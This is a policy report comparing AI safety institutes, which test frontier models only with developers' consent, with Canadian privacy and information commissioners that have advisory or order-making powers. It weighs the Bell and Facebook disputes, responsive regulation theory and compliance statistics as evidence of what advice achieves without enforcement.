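# Whether AI safety institutes without binding powers change what developers do

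## Advisory and order-making bodies, and how to tell whether they change behaviour

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and several other governments followed. Most institutes can test a model only if the company that built it agrees. When they find a problem, they can tell the company and recommend a response, but they cannot make it act.

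Among bodies with a long record, the closest parallel to an AI safety institute is the privacy authority, a public body that oversees how organisations use personal information (many countries call it a data protection authority). Some privacy authorities can only make recommendations, while others can order a company to stop a practice and fine it. Their history offers some evidence of what advice achieves without the power to enforce it. Using that evidence requires some care about which powers each authority has and what counts as an achievement.

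### Access, orders and penalties

An advisory body is a public body that can investigate or test and then recommend, but cannot order anyone to act. The decisions of an order-making body bind the organisation they address, subject to appeal. Discussions of "powers" or "teeth" often run together three things that a legislature can grant separately:

- Access power is the legal power to obtain documents, premises or models without the holder's consent.
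- Order power is the legal power to require an organisation to change or stop a practice.
- Penalty power is the legal power to fine for a breach or for ignoring an order.

Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner has long had access power but not the power to order companies to change their practices. Under the country's privacy law for businesses, which Parliament passed in 2000, the commissioner can investigate with or without a complaint and demand evidence, but the case ends in a report with recommendations. Stoddart (2005), in *Cherry Picking Among Apples and Oranges*, an essay on the office she then held, called its investigative powers "extraordinary" and explained them as partly a counterpart to the missing order power. Lawyers may call a demand for a document an "order of production", but this is still access power, because it gets the commissioner the document without requiring the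 company to change its practice.

The same distinction matters for AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including, as separate items, the lack of a legal power to obtain models and the lack of a power to restrict or halt their release. If Parliament closed only the first gap, British testers could obtain every new model but could not restrict or halt its release.

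### What AI safety institutes are

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. It became an institute that November, around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three were technical government bodies with a remit for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

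Britain deliberately gave its AI safety institute no binding powers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator" and will not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI policies, classifies it as an advisory body.

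The institute's central activity is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. The most important models to test are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Our First Year*, written by Ilott and Leung when they were the institute's director and chief technology officer, describes the methods. Automated tests use hundreds of questions to assess quickly what a model can do. In "red-teaming", specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios with the model in depth. In uplift studies, which resemble medical trials, ordinary users such as novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with the AI's help, and researchers measure whether that help improves their results. The institute evaluated 16 models using these methods in its first year, but it does not certify any of them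 as safe.

All of this depends on access that developers grant voluntarily and, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) stresses, can withdraw at any time. Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. Two years later, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out that the institute still had no legal power to compel access. According to a statement of 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's evaluations.

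The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as has the American body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Canadian AI Safety Institute uses the same abbreviation. Unlike the other members, the European Union's AI Office enforces the Union's AI law as well as testing models.

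### How advice can work without force

Companies may follow advice simply because it is useful, for example when the adviser has expertise they lack. The British founding paper argued that only governments can run AI evaluations touching national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A developer that learns its model could help someone build a weapon has its own reasons to fix the model. Advice works when the company and the adviser want roughly the same thing, but it is much less dependable when the fix is expensive or delays a launch. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company's safety assessment differs from the public body's.

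Publicity gives the adviser some leverage in those harder cases. Ayres and Braithwaite's study of how regulators and businesses deal with each other, *Responsive Regulation* (1992), drew on interviews with executives of large corporations that had been through public scandals. Serious financial damage was not widespread, but the executives still cared deeply because they valued their own and the company's reputation for its own sake. But an advisory body cannot always publish. The Canadian commissioner owes the parties a legal duty of confidentiality and may name a company only where the public interest outweighs that duty. Ilott and Leung noted that AISI cannot release all its results, because they often contain sensitive material.

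Reputation with customers can give developers a commercial reason to cooperate with testers and fix what they find, since a bank or hospital may prefer an AI supplier that has let outsiders test its models. The institutes weaken this incentive by refusing to issue certificates, though they are probably right to refuse. Without certificates, customers often learn little more than that testing took place.

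Another factor is the background threat of a law, lawsuit, order or other government action if the company ignores the advice. The threat need not come from the adviser. In Canada a complainant, or the commissioner with the complainant's consent, can take a case to the Federal Court, which hears it afresh. The threat can also apply to a whole industry. Ayres and Braithwaite observed that trade associations sometimes press their members to cooperate with a mild rule because its failure could bring a harsher one.

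The threat of legislation or court action makes an advisory body's influence hard to judge. A company that gives way because it fears a new law looks the same from outside as one that the adviser has convinced, so some changes credited to persuasion may be partly due to a parliament or a court.

### Persuasion beneath sanctions

Ayres and Braithwaite developed this mixture of advice and threat into a theory called responsive regulation. They assume that the same manager can want to make a profit, obey the law and think of herself as responsible, and that the strongest motive varies with the occasion. A regulator that only persuades will fail whenever profit matters most. One that mostly punishes will offend managers who meant to comply, spend its budget in court and encourage companies to look for loopholes.

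Persuasion alone does get results in their account. Braithwaite accompanied nursing-home inspectors and reported that even in a jurisdiction that never prosecuted, profit-making homes agreed surprisingly often to costly changes. Some managers said they did so simply because it was the law. But other companies do not comply so willingly, and they influence the rest. The book cites Chester Bowles, who concluded from his wartime experience at the US Office of Price Administration that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. Those figures are one official's impression, and the proportions surely differ between industries.

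Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that a regulator cooperate first, punish a company that cheats, and forgive it once it returns to compliance. This requires a range of sanctions, which they drew as a pyramid. At the base, where most of the work happens, inspectors persuade. Above that come a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally its permanent loss. The middle steps matter because a regulator whose only sanction is to close a business can hardly ever use it, and the business knows this. The theory predicts that the more severe the sanctions a regulator can escalate to, the more of its work will be done by persuasion. An advisory body can only persuade, unless another part of the state can impose sanctions.

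The book offers less evidence than the theory's fame might suggest. An earlier survey of 96 Australian agencies found a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them, including a central bank that could take over other banks. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that the data could not show which agencies achieved their goals. The survey therefore shows that strong powers and a soft approach go together in practice, but not whether the combination works better. The *responsive regulation* page on John Braithwaite's website lists later studies that support the theory, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence, but he is the theory's co-author, so the list is not a neutral survey of the field. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (Braithwaite, 2014) also qualifies the claim that tough sanctions at the peak push regulation down towards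 persuasion, because violence at the peak can be counterproductive.

The opposing worry is that sanctions destroy the cooperation they are supposed to support. Stoddart explained the Canadian model in these terms, saying that a company that trusts the process will examine its own conduct openly and change it willingly. On this view, the power to issue orders brings stricter procedural requirements and a more adversarial, litigious style, and the resulting settlement may not last as well as one the company chose for itself.

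Both camps accept that a regulator which punishes first will spoil cooperation, but they disagree about whether a sanction held in reserve helps. Ayres and Braithwaite think it does, partly because it strengthens people inside the company who already wanted the change. Braithwaite saw mine safety directors take an inspector aside and point out hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. Stoddart reasons that merely having the power changes an investigation, because anything a company volunteers could support an order against it. However, her own office did not rely on persuasion alone, since it was backed by the Federal Court.

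The worry is more serious the more a body relies on what companies volunteer. A privacy authority with the power to demand access can get evidence from a company that has stopped cooperating, but an AI institute with voluntary access cannot. A developer could decline a test if it expected a bad result to lead to an order. The power to issue orders without the power to demand access may therefore be the worst combination for an AI institute.

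### Why a compliance rate is not an effect

An advisory body's effect is the difference between what companies did and what they would have done had the body not existed. Its compliance rate, the share of its recommendations that recipients carry out, is the obvious way to score it but does not measure that difference.

A body's compliance rate can differ widely from its effect on behaviour. Officials who know they cannot enforce a recommendation have a reason to leave out whatever the company would refuse, and a body that asks only for what it will get can score close to 100 per cent. Companies may also have planned the change already. If testers report a weakness that a developer's engineers were due to repair the following week, the repair counts as compliance even though it would have happened without the report.

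An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose an advisory body and an order-making body each ask for 100 changes.

| Invented figures | Advisory body | Order-making body |
|---|---|---|
| Changes it asked for | 100 | 100 |
| Changes companies made | 90 | 75 |
| Of these, changes they would have made anyway | 60 | 15 |
| Effect | 30 | 60 |

The advisory body has the better compliance rate, 90 per cent against 75, and half the effect.

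The same figures are also a reason not to credit the whole difference to legal force. Excluding changes that companies would have made anyway, the advisory body won 30 of its 40 requests, or 75 per cent, and the order-making body won 60 of 85, or about 71 per cent. The order-making body achieved more in total because it asked for more changes that companies did not already intend to make. It may have asked for more because it could compel them, in which case its legal power still explains the result, but indirectly.

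Compliance rates can also understate a body's influence, because they count only responses to recommendations. They leave out a company that improves its practices because it expects an investigation, and a competitor that reads a published finding and follows it. They also count every change equally, though one may be a reworded notice and another the withdrawal of a profitable product.

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without a body's involvement, so researchers have to approximate it. They can look for plans that predate the advice, compare conduct before and after a legislature changes a body's powers, or compare how one company responds to authorities with different powers over the same practice. These methods are weaker than an experiment but better than a percentage alone. Stoddart reported that 47 per cent of complaints under the Canadian business privacy law in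 2004 ended in settlement, mediation or early resolution, but that figure does not show how many of those companies would have satisfied the complainant anyway. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, which is weaker evidence still because it does not show whether anyone fixed them.

### Limits of the comparison with privacy authorities

A privacy authority applies a law that already binds the company. When Canada's commissioner recommends that a business stop collecting some kind of data, the recommendation is an expert opinion on the business's legal duties, and a court may later agree with it. AI safety institutes usually have no such law behind them. According to the Commons committee, Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance", so rejecting AISI's advice does not in itself break a rule that a court could enforce.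 The record of privacy authorities that can only recommend therefore probably overstates how much AI institutes can change what developers do.

The location of developers supports the same conclusion. The committee noted that firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The threat of British legislation puts less pressure on these firms than a Canadian court puts on a Canadian shop.

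Other differences favour the institutes. They have knowledge that developers want, whereas few companies have welcomed contact from a privacy commissioner. They also deal with the same few developers release after release. Ayres and Braithwaite expected persuasion to fail with a profit-seeking firm that meets its regulator only once, and to work better when both sides know they will meet again.

The hardest difference to allow for is that AI safety has no agreed standard. Privacy statutes contain principles, however vague, against which an authority can judge a practice. The first of the committee's ten gaps is that Britain has no definition of acceptable harm from AI and no risk thresholds. A developer can therefore accept all of an institute's findings and release the model unchanged without crossing any agreed line.

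## Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner: recommendations without orders

Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner has spent 25 years trying to change how companies behave without the power to order them to. The commissioner is an agent of Parliament, approved by both houses and reporting to them rather than to a minister. The office oversees companies under the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which took effect in 2001 and sets out broad principles on matters such as consent, security and people's access to their own information.

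### From complaint to court

Most investigations begin with a complaint, but the commissioner can open one without a complaint if there are reasonable grounds. Investigators can summon witnesses, take evidence under oath, demand documents and enter business premises. Obstructing them is an offence for which a court can fine a company.

The commissioner normally has a year to report on whether the company broke the law and what it should do in response. If the company has already given a fair and reasonable response, the commissioner can drop the case. Since 2015, companies have also been able to sign compliance agreements, which the commissioner can ask the Federal Court to enforce.

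When a company rejects the report, the commissioner cannot force it to comply. The complainant or the commissioner then has a year to go to the Federal Court, which can order the company to correct its practices and pay damages. The judge hears the case afresh, so the commissioner has to prove the breach again.

The office's general guidance has the same limit. In October 2026 it published a code on children's privacy that repeatedly states what companies "must" do. *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026), from the Canadian Privacy Law Blog, notes that some of these duties come directly from PIPEDA, but others are the commissioner's interpretation of it, and the courts ultimately decide what the law requires.

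A recent case involving Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows how the office works before anyone goes to court. After many people complained that they could not get back into hacked or disabled accounts, the office began talking to the company in February 2025. According to Meta's *Compliance Letter to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), the company responded with a portal for privacy requests, new recovery pages for hacked accounts and a revised appeal process. Complaints to the office still kept increasing, and the commissioner opened a formal investigation in April 2026. In the letter, which the office published on 3 December, Meta promised further changes within six months.

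In return, the commissioner suspended the investigation, and he will end it if he is satisfied that Meta has kept its promises. If he is not, he must give the company 30 days to put things right before he resumes the investigation. Meta admitted no wrongdoing and promised only "reasonable efforts". The formal investigation seems to have produced commitments that 14 months of talks had not, but nobody yet knows whether those commitments will reduce the complaints. The earlier talks show that compliance rates can mislead, because Meta made several improvements that an office could have counted as successes while the underlying problem got worse.

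### What Houle and Sossin found

In April 2009 the office asked two law professors, France Houle and Lorne Sossin, whether this way of regulating companies was effective. Their study, *Powers and Functions of the Ombudsman* (2010), is among the most thorough examinations of an advisory privacy authority. They called the office's approach the "ombuds model", after the ombudsmen who investigate complaints against governments and rely on persuasion to resolve them.

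Parliament chose the model after little discussion of which kind of institution would best apply the new law, according to a study by Houle and Sossin summarised in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *OPC's resumé of the report, Powers and Functions of the Ombudsman* (2011). The choice did not rest on evidence that the model worked. The government wanted to save money, avoid creating another bureaucracy and spare businesses a heavy burden when internet commerce was new. Houle and Sossin described the result as a compromise between companies worried about intrusive regulation and politicians worried about people's data.

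The study drew on policy documents, earlier research, the office's record of using its powers, comparisons with other regulators, and anonymous interviews with private stakeholders. Interviewees from industry groups tended to prefer the existing arrangement and regarded the Federal Court as a sufficient "stick". Most of the others wanted the commissioner to have the power to issue orders but use it sparingly. Those positions are what one would expect given each side's interests, so the interviews are better evidence of what each side wanted than of what companies did.

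Houle and Sossin took their evidence on actual compliance from studies by the office itself and by the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), a law clinic at the University of Ottawa. The studies indicated that many businesses were still breaking the law almost ten years after it took effect.

They concluded that the model worked considerably better with large companies than with small and medium-sized ones. The office had built working relationships with banks, insurers and other big firms, and raised their compliance. Small businesses tended to see privacy as an extra cost with little benefit, and the office had given them little reason to think otherwise.

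This may be encouraging for AI safety institutes, which deal mostly with large companies, but the study could not separate the effect of size from other differences. Banks and insurers, for instance, already answer to financial regulators with strong powers and employ compliance staff, so they might have complied with a privacy law whoever oversaw it. A small shop may never have heard from the commissioner, in which case the lack of contact was as much of a problem as the commissioner's lack of power to issue orders.

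Houle and Sossin then considered what would happen if the office gained limited powers of compulsion. They used four criteria from the privacy scholars Colin Bennett and Charles Raab.

| Criterion | What it asks | Expected result of limited new powers |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | What does the system cost to set up? | Some possible extra expenses, but no clear reason for a significant change in budget or staff |
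| Efficiency | What does it achieve for that cost? | Better results for the same effort, with less need for court cases |
| Effectiveness | How far does it achieve its purpose? | Higher compliance, especially among small and medium-sized firms |
| Equity | Does it protect everyone equally? | Better protection for customers of small firms |

These are predictions, and Houle and Sossin acknowledged that effectiveness "is impossible to measure without specific benchmarks and targets", which the office did not have. It counted complaints and their outcomes, but they thought those figures were open to too many interpretations to show whether the office was working. A rise in complaints, for example, could mean that companies were behaving worse or that more people had heard of the commissioner. They recommended that the office set targets for compliance, track it over time and publish a longer-term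 plan, as the US Federal Trade Commission did.

The study therefore cannot show how much compliance the office had caused, or how much more it would get from new powers. Its claim that "only the threat of penalties" would change how small firms behave was also overstated. That claim was based mainly on the experience of provincial commissioners with stronger powers. The office's lack of success with small firms shows that its existing efforts were not enough, but not that better outreach would also have failed.

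Their proposal was modest. They wanted the office to be able to fine companies, mainly small and medium-sized ones, and they opposed "broad and intrusive powers, such as cessation orders". They called this "order-making", though it was mostly a power to impose penalties. They expected the threat of fines to influence companies more than the fines themselves, much as Ayres and Braithwaite would have predicted. They recognised the danger that companies would become more adversarial, which Stoddart had stressed, but thought it exaggerated.

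They also suggested that the office try a certificate or rating for companies with good privacy practices, similar to the hygiene notices in restaurant windows. They doubted that this would achieve much alone. It would need governments or large buyers to favour companies with good ratings. AI testing would need the same kind of support to affect sales.

Houle and Sossin thought media attention mattered as much as any regulatory power to the office's effectiveness in dealing with the largest technology companies. Two later disputes tested that view.

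### Bell gives way

In November 2013 Bell, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, started a programme to sell advertising targeted using customer profiles. The profiles combined records of web browsing, app use, television viewing and calls with account details such as age range and postcode. Bell included customers in the programme unless they opted out. The commissioner's office received about 170 complaints.

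The office published its findings in April 2015. Bell had agreed to several changes during the investigation but refused the most important one, obtaining customers' express consent before using their data in this way. Daniel Therrien, then the commissioner, made the refusal public and raised the possibility of going to the Federal Court. Within a week Bell said it would comply, withdrew the programme and promised to delete the profiles. When it introduced a similar programme a few years later, it asked customers for permission first.

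This was a real success for an advisory body. Bell had refused to make the change throughout a long investigation, so it clearly was not about to make it anyway, and the change affected the core of a product it hoped to make money from. Bell already knew the commissioner's view before the finding was made public, so the speed of its reversal suggests that the publicity changed its mind.

It is less clear which part of the pressure worked. Bell faced embarrassing headlines, a possible court case and possible damages claims from customers. Consumer groups had also complained about the programme to Canada's telecommunications regulator, which could issue binding orders to Bell. The company depended on Canadian customers and regulators for its business, so it had good reasons to avoid a long dispute. Even this success was slow, because the programme ran for about 17 months before Bell withdrew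 it.

### Facebook refuses

The Facebook dispute began in 2018, after newspapers reported that the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The data came from a personality quiz app called This Is Your Digital Life, which collected information about the people who installed it and their Facebook friends. Only 272 Canadians installed the app, but Facebook estimated that more than 600,000 Canadians may have had their data disclosed (CIPPIC, 2026).

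In April 2019, after a joint investigation, the federal commissioner and his counterpart in British Columbia found that Facebook had not obtained meaningful consent and had not adequately protected its users' information. They recommended that it fix both problems and submit to audits of its privacy practices for five years. Facebook disputed the findings and refused the audits.

The office had already investigated Facebook over much the same issue, after a complaint from CIPPIC. It found in 2009 that apps could collect too much information with too little oversight, and Facebook agreed to make changes. The 2019 report concluded that Facebook could have avoided or greatly reduced the risk of what followed if it had properly carried out the 2009 recommendations. At the time, though, the 2009 case looked like another success for persuasion, and a simple compliance rate would probably have counted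 it as a recommendation accepted.

Since it could not order Facebook to do anything, the office went to court.

| Date | Step | Time since the findings |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Commissioners publish their findings | |
| February 2020 | Federal commissioner applies to the Federal Court | 10 months |
| April 2023 | Federal Court rules for Facebook | 4 years |
| September 2024 | Federal Court of Appeal rules for the commissioner | 5 years 5 months |
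| June 2025 | Supreme Court agrees to hear Facebook's appeal | 6 years 2 months |
| March 2026 | Supreme Court hears the case and reserves judgment | 6 years 11 months |

In the first ruling, which followed a fresh hearing, Justice Michael Manson dismissed the commissioner's attempt to enforce the 2019 findings, as Tech Newsday's *Federal court backs Facebook in fight with Canada's privacy commissioner* (2023) reported. He thought the commissioner had brought too little evidence, and he noted that the office had not used its power to compel more from Facebook. The office was therefore partly responsible for its defeat.

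The Federal Court of Appeal disagreed with Manson. It held that Facebook had broken the law on both consent and security, and that the users' friends never had a proper chance to agree to the disclosure. The ruling, the latest in the case, came six and a half years after the scandal broke. National Magazine's *A strong signal to social media giants* reports that Philippe Dufresne, Therrien's successor as commissioner, said he expected Facebook to propose how it would comply. But the company appealed, and in December 2024 the appeal court suspended its own order.

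In early September 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada's online record of *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada* still showed no judgment. More than seven years after the findings, no court order against Facebook was in force.

Some of the delay arose because the questions were new. Swift (2025) pointed out that the Supreme Court had never before considered the central issues of consent and security in a case that the commissioner had brought. This is partly because most cases under the advisory model end in settlements or recommendations, which gives courts few opportunities to interpret the law. A company with enough money can therefore plausibly argue that the commissioner has got it wrong.

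Facebook also had a serious argument on the facts. The lawyer David Fraser told National Magazine that the company had fought the case from the start by arguing that nobody had proved the app or Cambridge Analytica collected Canadians' data. A company is entitled to test a disputed accusation in court, and a final ruling for Facebook would mean that the commissioner's recommendations had gone further than the law required.

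British and American regulators dealt with the same affair much faster. In October 2018 Britain's Information Commissioner fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law then allowed. Facebook appealed but settled a year later, paying the fine without admitting liability. The sum was less than ten minutes of the company's revenue, so the fine itself is unlikely to have changed anything.

In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Trade Commission announced in July 2019 that Facebook would pay $5 billion and accept a 20-year order requiring a privacy committee on its board and regular assessments by an outside body. Three months earlier, Facebook had refused five years of audits in Canada. The American penalty covered other conduct besides the Cambridge Analytica affair, including how Facebook used phone numbers and facial recognition.

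The Federal Trade Commission had also investigated Facebook's privacy practices around 2010, and it turned the company's promises into a binding order that took effect in 2012. It could therefore seek that penalty when it concluded that Facebook had broken those promises. The Canadian office had obtained promises on some of the same subjects in 2009, but no order backed them, so it had to begin a new investigation and then prove a new case.

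This comparison is about the closest evidence in the record of what an order power adds, because it involves the same company and much of the same conduct. It is imperfect because the United States is Facebook's home and largest source of revenue, so an American regulator could threaten the company in ways that a Canadian one could not, whatever its legal powers. Canada's Competition Bureau offers a partial check on this. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to a C$9 million penalty to settle the Bureau's complaint about misleading privacy claims, including claims about what apps could see. A Canadian body that could ask for a penalty thus got one within about two years of the scandal, though for misleading the public and not for breaking PIPEDA.

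### The argument over order powers

Defenders of the existing model argue that most companies follow the commissioner's recommendations and the few that refuse can be taken to court, so order powers would solve a problem that hardly exists. The industry groups that Houle and Sossin interviewed took this position. The European Commission gave it some support when it reviewed PIPEDA and concluded that access to the Federal Court made up for the commissioner's lack of enforcement powers. Stoddart's argument that companies are more open with an adviser than with a judge also supports the existing model.

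The other side replies that refusals are concentrated in the cases that matter most. The Facebook case counts as a single refusal in a compliance rate, although it may have affected more than 600,000 people. Large companies also have the means to wait, and the threat of Federal Court action is weaker if a company can expect to continue its practices for years before it has to change anything.

By 2013, her last year as commissioner, Stoddart had changed her mind and was asking for stronger enforcement powers. She argued that the law gave global technology companies too little reason to comply. The House of Commons ethics committee recommended giving the office the power to issue orders in 2018, and Dufresne asked for it again in December 2024. Stoddart's change of mind carries some weight because she had run the advisory system for most of a decade and had defended it publicly. But the office's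 requests are not independent evidence, since it would gain power if they were granted.

The office's later disputes with technology companies give the critics more evidence. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, rejected the commissioner's findings in 2021. Google's case has been even slower than Facebook's. In 2017, a person complained that searches for their name brought up old and harmful news articles. Google spent years disputing whether PIPEDA covered its search engine, then refused the commissioner's recommendation to remove the results. In August 2026, the commissioner asked the Federal Court to order Google to remove them, Global News reported in *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over 'right to be forgotten' case*.

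The critics have the stronger case, but they sometimes expect too much from order powers. Facebook could have appealed an order, as it did the court's ruling, and a court might well have suspended the order in the meantime. But a company facing a binding order must comply unless it persuades a court to intervene, whereas under PIPEDA a company that refuses a recommendation can carry on as before until the commissioner wins in court. This difference matters most when a company has a weak case and mainly wants to delay, and least when the law is in doubt, as it was for Facebook.

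The defenders are right that a recommendation appears to be enough for most companies most of the time, and Bell shows that it can sometimes be enough even when money is at stake. But Canada lacks a good way to deal with the rest. Houle and Sossin were wrong to suggest that orders were less necessary for big business. Large firms did cooperate more on ordinary matters, but they also had the means to resist when a recommendation threatened something valuable. AI developers deciding whether to delay a major release are likely to be in a similar position to large firms facing such a threat.

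### Reform

Canadian governments have accepted the case for stronger powers since at least 2020 but have not passed a law. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) counts three attempts in six years. The first two, in 2020 and 2022, died before becoming law. The 2022 bill would have let the commissioner recommend a fine but left the decision to a new tribunal. Critics thought this would make enforcement weaker and slower, according to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*.

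The government introduced the third bill, C-36, on 15 June 2026. It would allow binding orders, penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, and fines of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent for the most serious offences, whichever is greater in each case (Government of Canada, 2026).

However, the existing commissioner would receive none of these powers. The bill would give all private-sector privacy work to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which would also police harmful content online. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), Dufresne welcomed the bill's stronger enforcement and noted without further comment that his office would lose its private-sector role.

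The law professor Michael Geist was much more critical in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* (2026). He objected that the Cabinet would choose the new privacy commissioner from among the commission's members, whereas the present one answers to Parliament. He knew of no comparable democracy that makes one body responsible for both business privacy and online harms, and he asked whether the change could endanger the European Union's recognition of Canadian privacy law, which depends on an independent authority.

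Houle and Sossin made a reasonable argument for a separate institution in 2010. They doubted that one person could act as an ombudsman when dealing with government and a judge when dealing with companies without losing credibility, especially when both had committed the same kind of breach. They suggested either treating government and business alike under a single law or creating two agencies. But a new agency for business would not have to report to Cabinet appointees or also handle online harms. Canada may gain a body that can issue orders but lose some of the independence that made its advisory body persuasive.

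None of this will happen soon. The House of Commons had not begun debating the bill at second reading by late July, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). In October, Geist's *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280* (2026) listed privacy reform among the digital bills that Parliament was dealing with after the summer. Even if the bill passes, it is expected to take effect only in about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). With two earlier bills having failed and a four-year wait for this one, the prospect of a new law puts little pressure on companies to follow the federal commissioner's recommendations. Until the law takes effect, disputes over rejected recommendations will still go through the Federal Court, as Facebook's did.

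## Canadian commissioners who can give orders

Canada's four largest provinces, Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, have given their commissioners the power to issue binding orders, which the federal Privacy Commissioner lacks. In each province, one office oversees both privacy and public access to government records, and it can end a dispute with an order that the losing side may challenge in court. These orders also apply to private companies, except in Ontario, which has no general privacy law for business. The other three provinces later used them against Clearview AI. Since 2023, Quebec's commission has also been able to fine companies.

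### Orders kept in reserve

The provincial procedure usually begins with mediation. If that fails, the commissioner hears both sides and makes an order. *Strengthening oversight* (2015), by the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada, explains that a public body that objects to an order has to go to court itself, where the judge considers only the evidence that the commissioner had. Under PIPEDA, the complainant or the commissioner has to start the court case, and the judge can consider new evidence.

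Commissioners in most of these provinces use their order power sparingly and prefer to settle complaints informally, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *The Offices of the Information and Privacy Commissioners*, a report on whether to merge two federal offices. They still consider the power essential because it gives both sides a reason to settle on sensible terms.

Ayres and Braithwaite's theory predicts this pattern, but a high settlement rate does not prove that the power to issue orders causes the settlements. The federal Privacy Commissioner, who had no such power, resolved 97 per cent of complaints and incidents to the office's own satisfaction in 2017–18, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *A modern and effective compliance framework with enhanced enforcement mechanisms*. Most complaints settle under either system. Order power may improve the terms of those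 settlements, which a settlement rate does not measure.

Houle and Sossin doubted Stoddart's warning because experience in the provinces, they wrote, "suggests these risks may be overstated", including the risks of more litigation and higher costs. This is reasonable evidence that order power and cooperation can coexist, but weaker evidence that order power has no downside. These provinces gave their commissioners order power over businesses from the start, so nobody could observe how open the same companies would have been if the commissioners could only advise.

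Alasdair Roberts, a professor quoted by the Department of Justice Canada, blamed the advisory model itself for conflict. He argued that a commissioner who can only apply moral pressure becomes an advocate, and that officials then feel free to advocate for the other side. In his view, a commissioner who has to rule on disputes must be more restrained to avoid accusations of bias. The department's report also considered the risk that order-making would become almost as slow and expensive as going to court, but found that this had not happened in most of the provinces.

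### The federal change of 2019

The Information Commissioner of Canada offers a better test, because the office once could only give advice and can now issue orders. The Commissioner, who is separate from the Privacy Commissioner, handles complaints about late answers, long extensions and refusals to release records under the Access to Information Act. The Act lets people request government records and normally gives the department or agency 30 days to answer, but allows reasonable extensions.

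Like the Privacy Commissioner, the Information Commissioner has long had the power to obtain records, but until 2019 she could only recommend what a department should do. In *Strengthening oversight*, her office asked for the power to issue orders and predicted that departments would answer faster if they knew she could set a deadline. It also expected published orders to set precedents that would keep the same disputes from recurring. The office asked for a way to have the Federal Court certify her orders as its own, so that a department that ignored a certified order would face proceedings for contempt of court.

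Parliament gave the Information Commissioner the power to issue orders but did not provide for certifying them in court. British Columbia lets its commissioner's orders be registered with the province's supreme court, according to a speaker in the parliamentary record at openparliament.ca. The Senate voted for something similar, but the cabinet rejected the change in June 2019 (Corp Comm Connects, 2019). Court hearings still start afresh under the new law, so departments can bring new evidence when they challenge an order. This left the commissioner with no power to impose penalties and no quick way to enforce orders.

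### Before and after

In 2018–19, the last full year of the advisory system, the office completed 2,608 investigations. It settled or resolved 983 and judged the complaint well founded in another 724. Complainants got more information or a faster answer in about two thirds of all investigations, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *2018–19 annual report*.

Commissioner Caroline Maynard made written recommendations in only 29 of those investigations. National Defence accepted her recommendations in full. The Privy Council Office, the prime minister's department, did not reply in time to her recommendations on eight complaints about political staff's travel expenses. The federal police twice refused to release firearm serial numbers, and she took both cases to the Federal Court.

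The figures for the following years come mainly from the office's *2024-2025 Annual Report* and its *2025-2026 Annual Report*.

| Year to March | Complaints accepted | Investigations concluded | Formal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 2,467 | 2,608 | 29 sets of recommendations |
| 2019–20 | 6,173 | 5,528 | No orders |
| 2020–21 | 4,068 | 4,060 | 2 orders |
| 2021–22 | 6,945 | 6,787 | 27 orders |
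| 2022–23 | 7,407 | 8,089 | 157 orders |
| 2023–24 | 3,361 | 4,183 | 310 orders |
| 2024–25 | 3,626 | 4,108 | 375 orders |
| 2025–26 | 3,900 | 3,955 | 340 orders |

Even at their peak, orders followed only about 9 per cent of investigations, so this office too settles far more cases than it resolves by order. The sharp increase in orders is not clearly good news, because Maynard issues one only when other means have failed, and in 2025–26 she needed one for about half of the complaints she found well founded.

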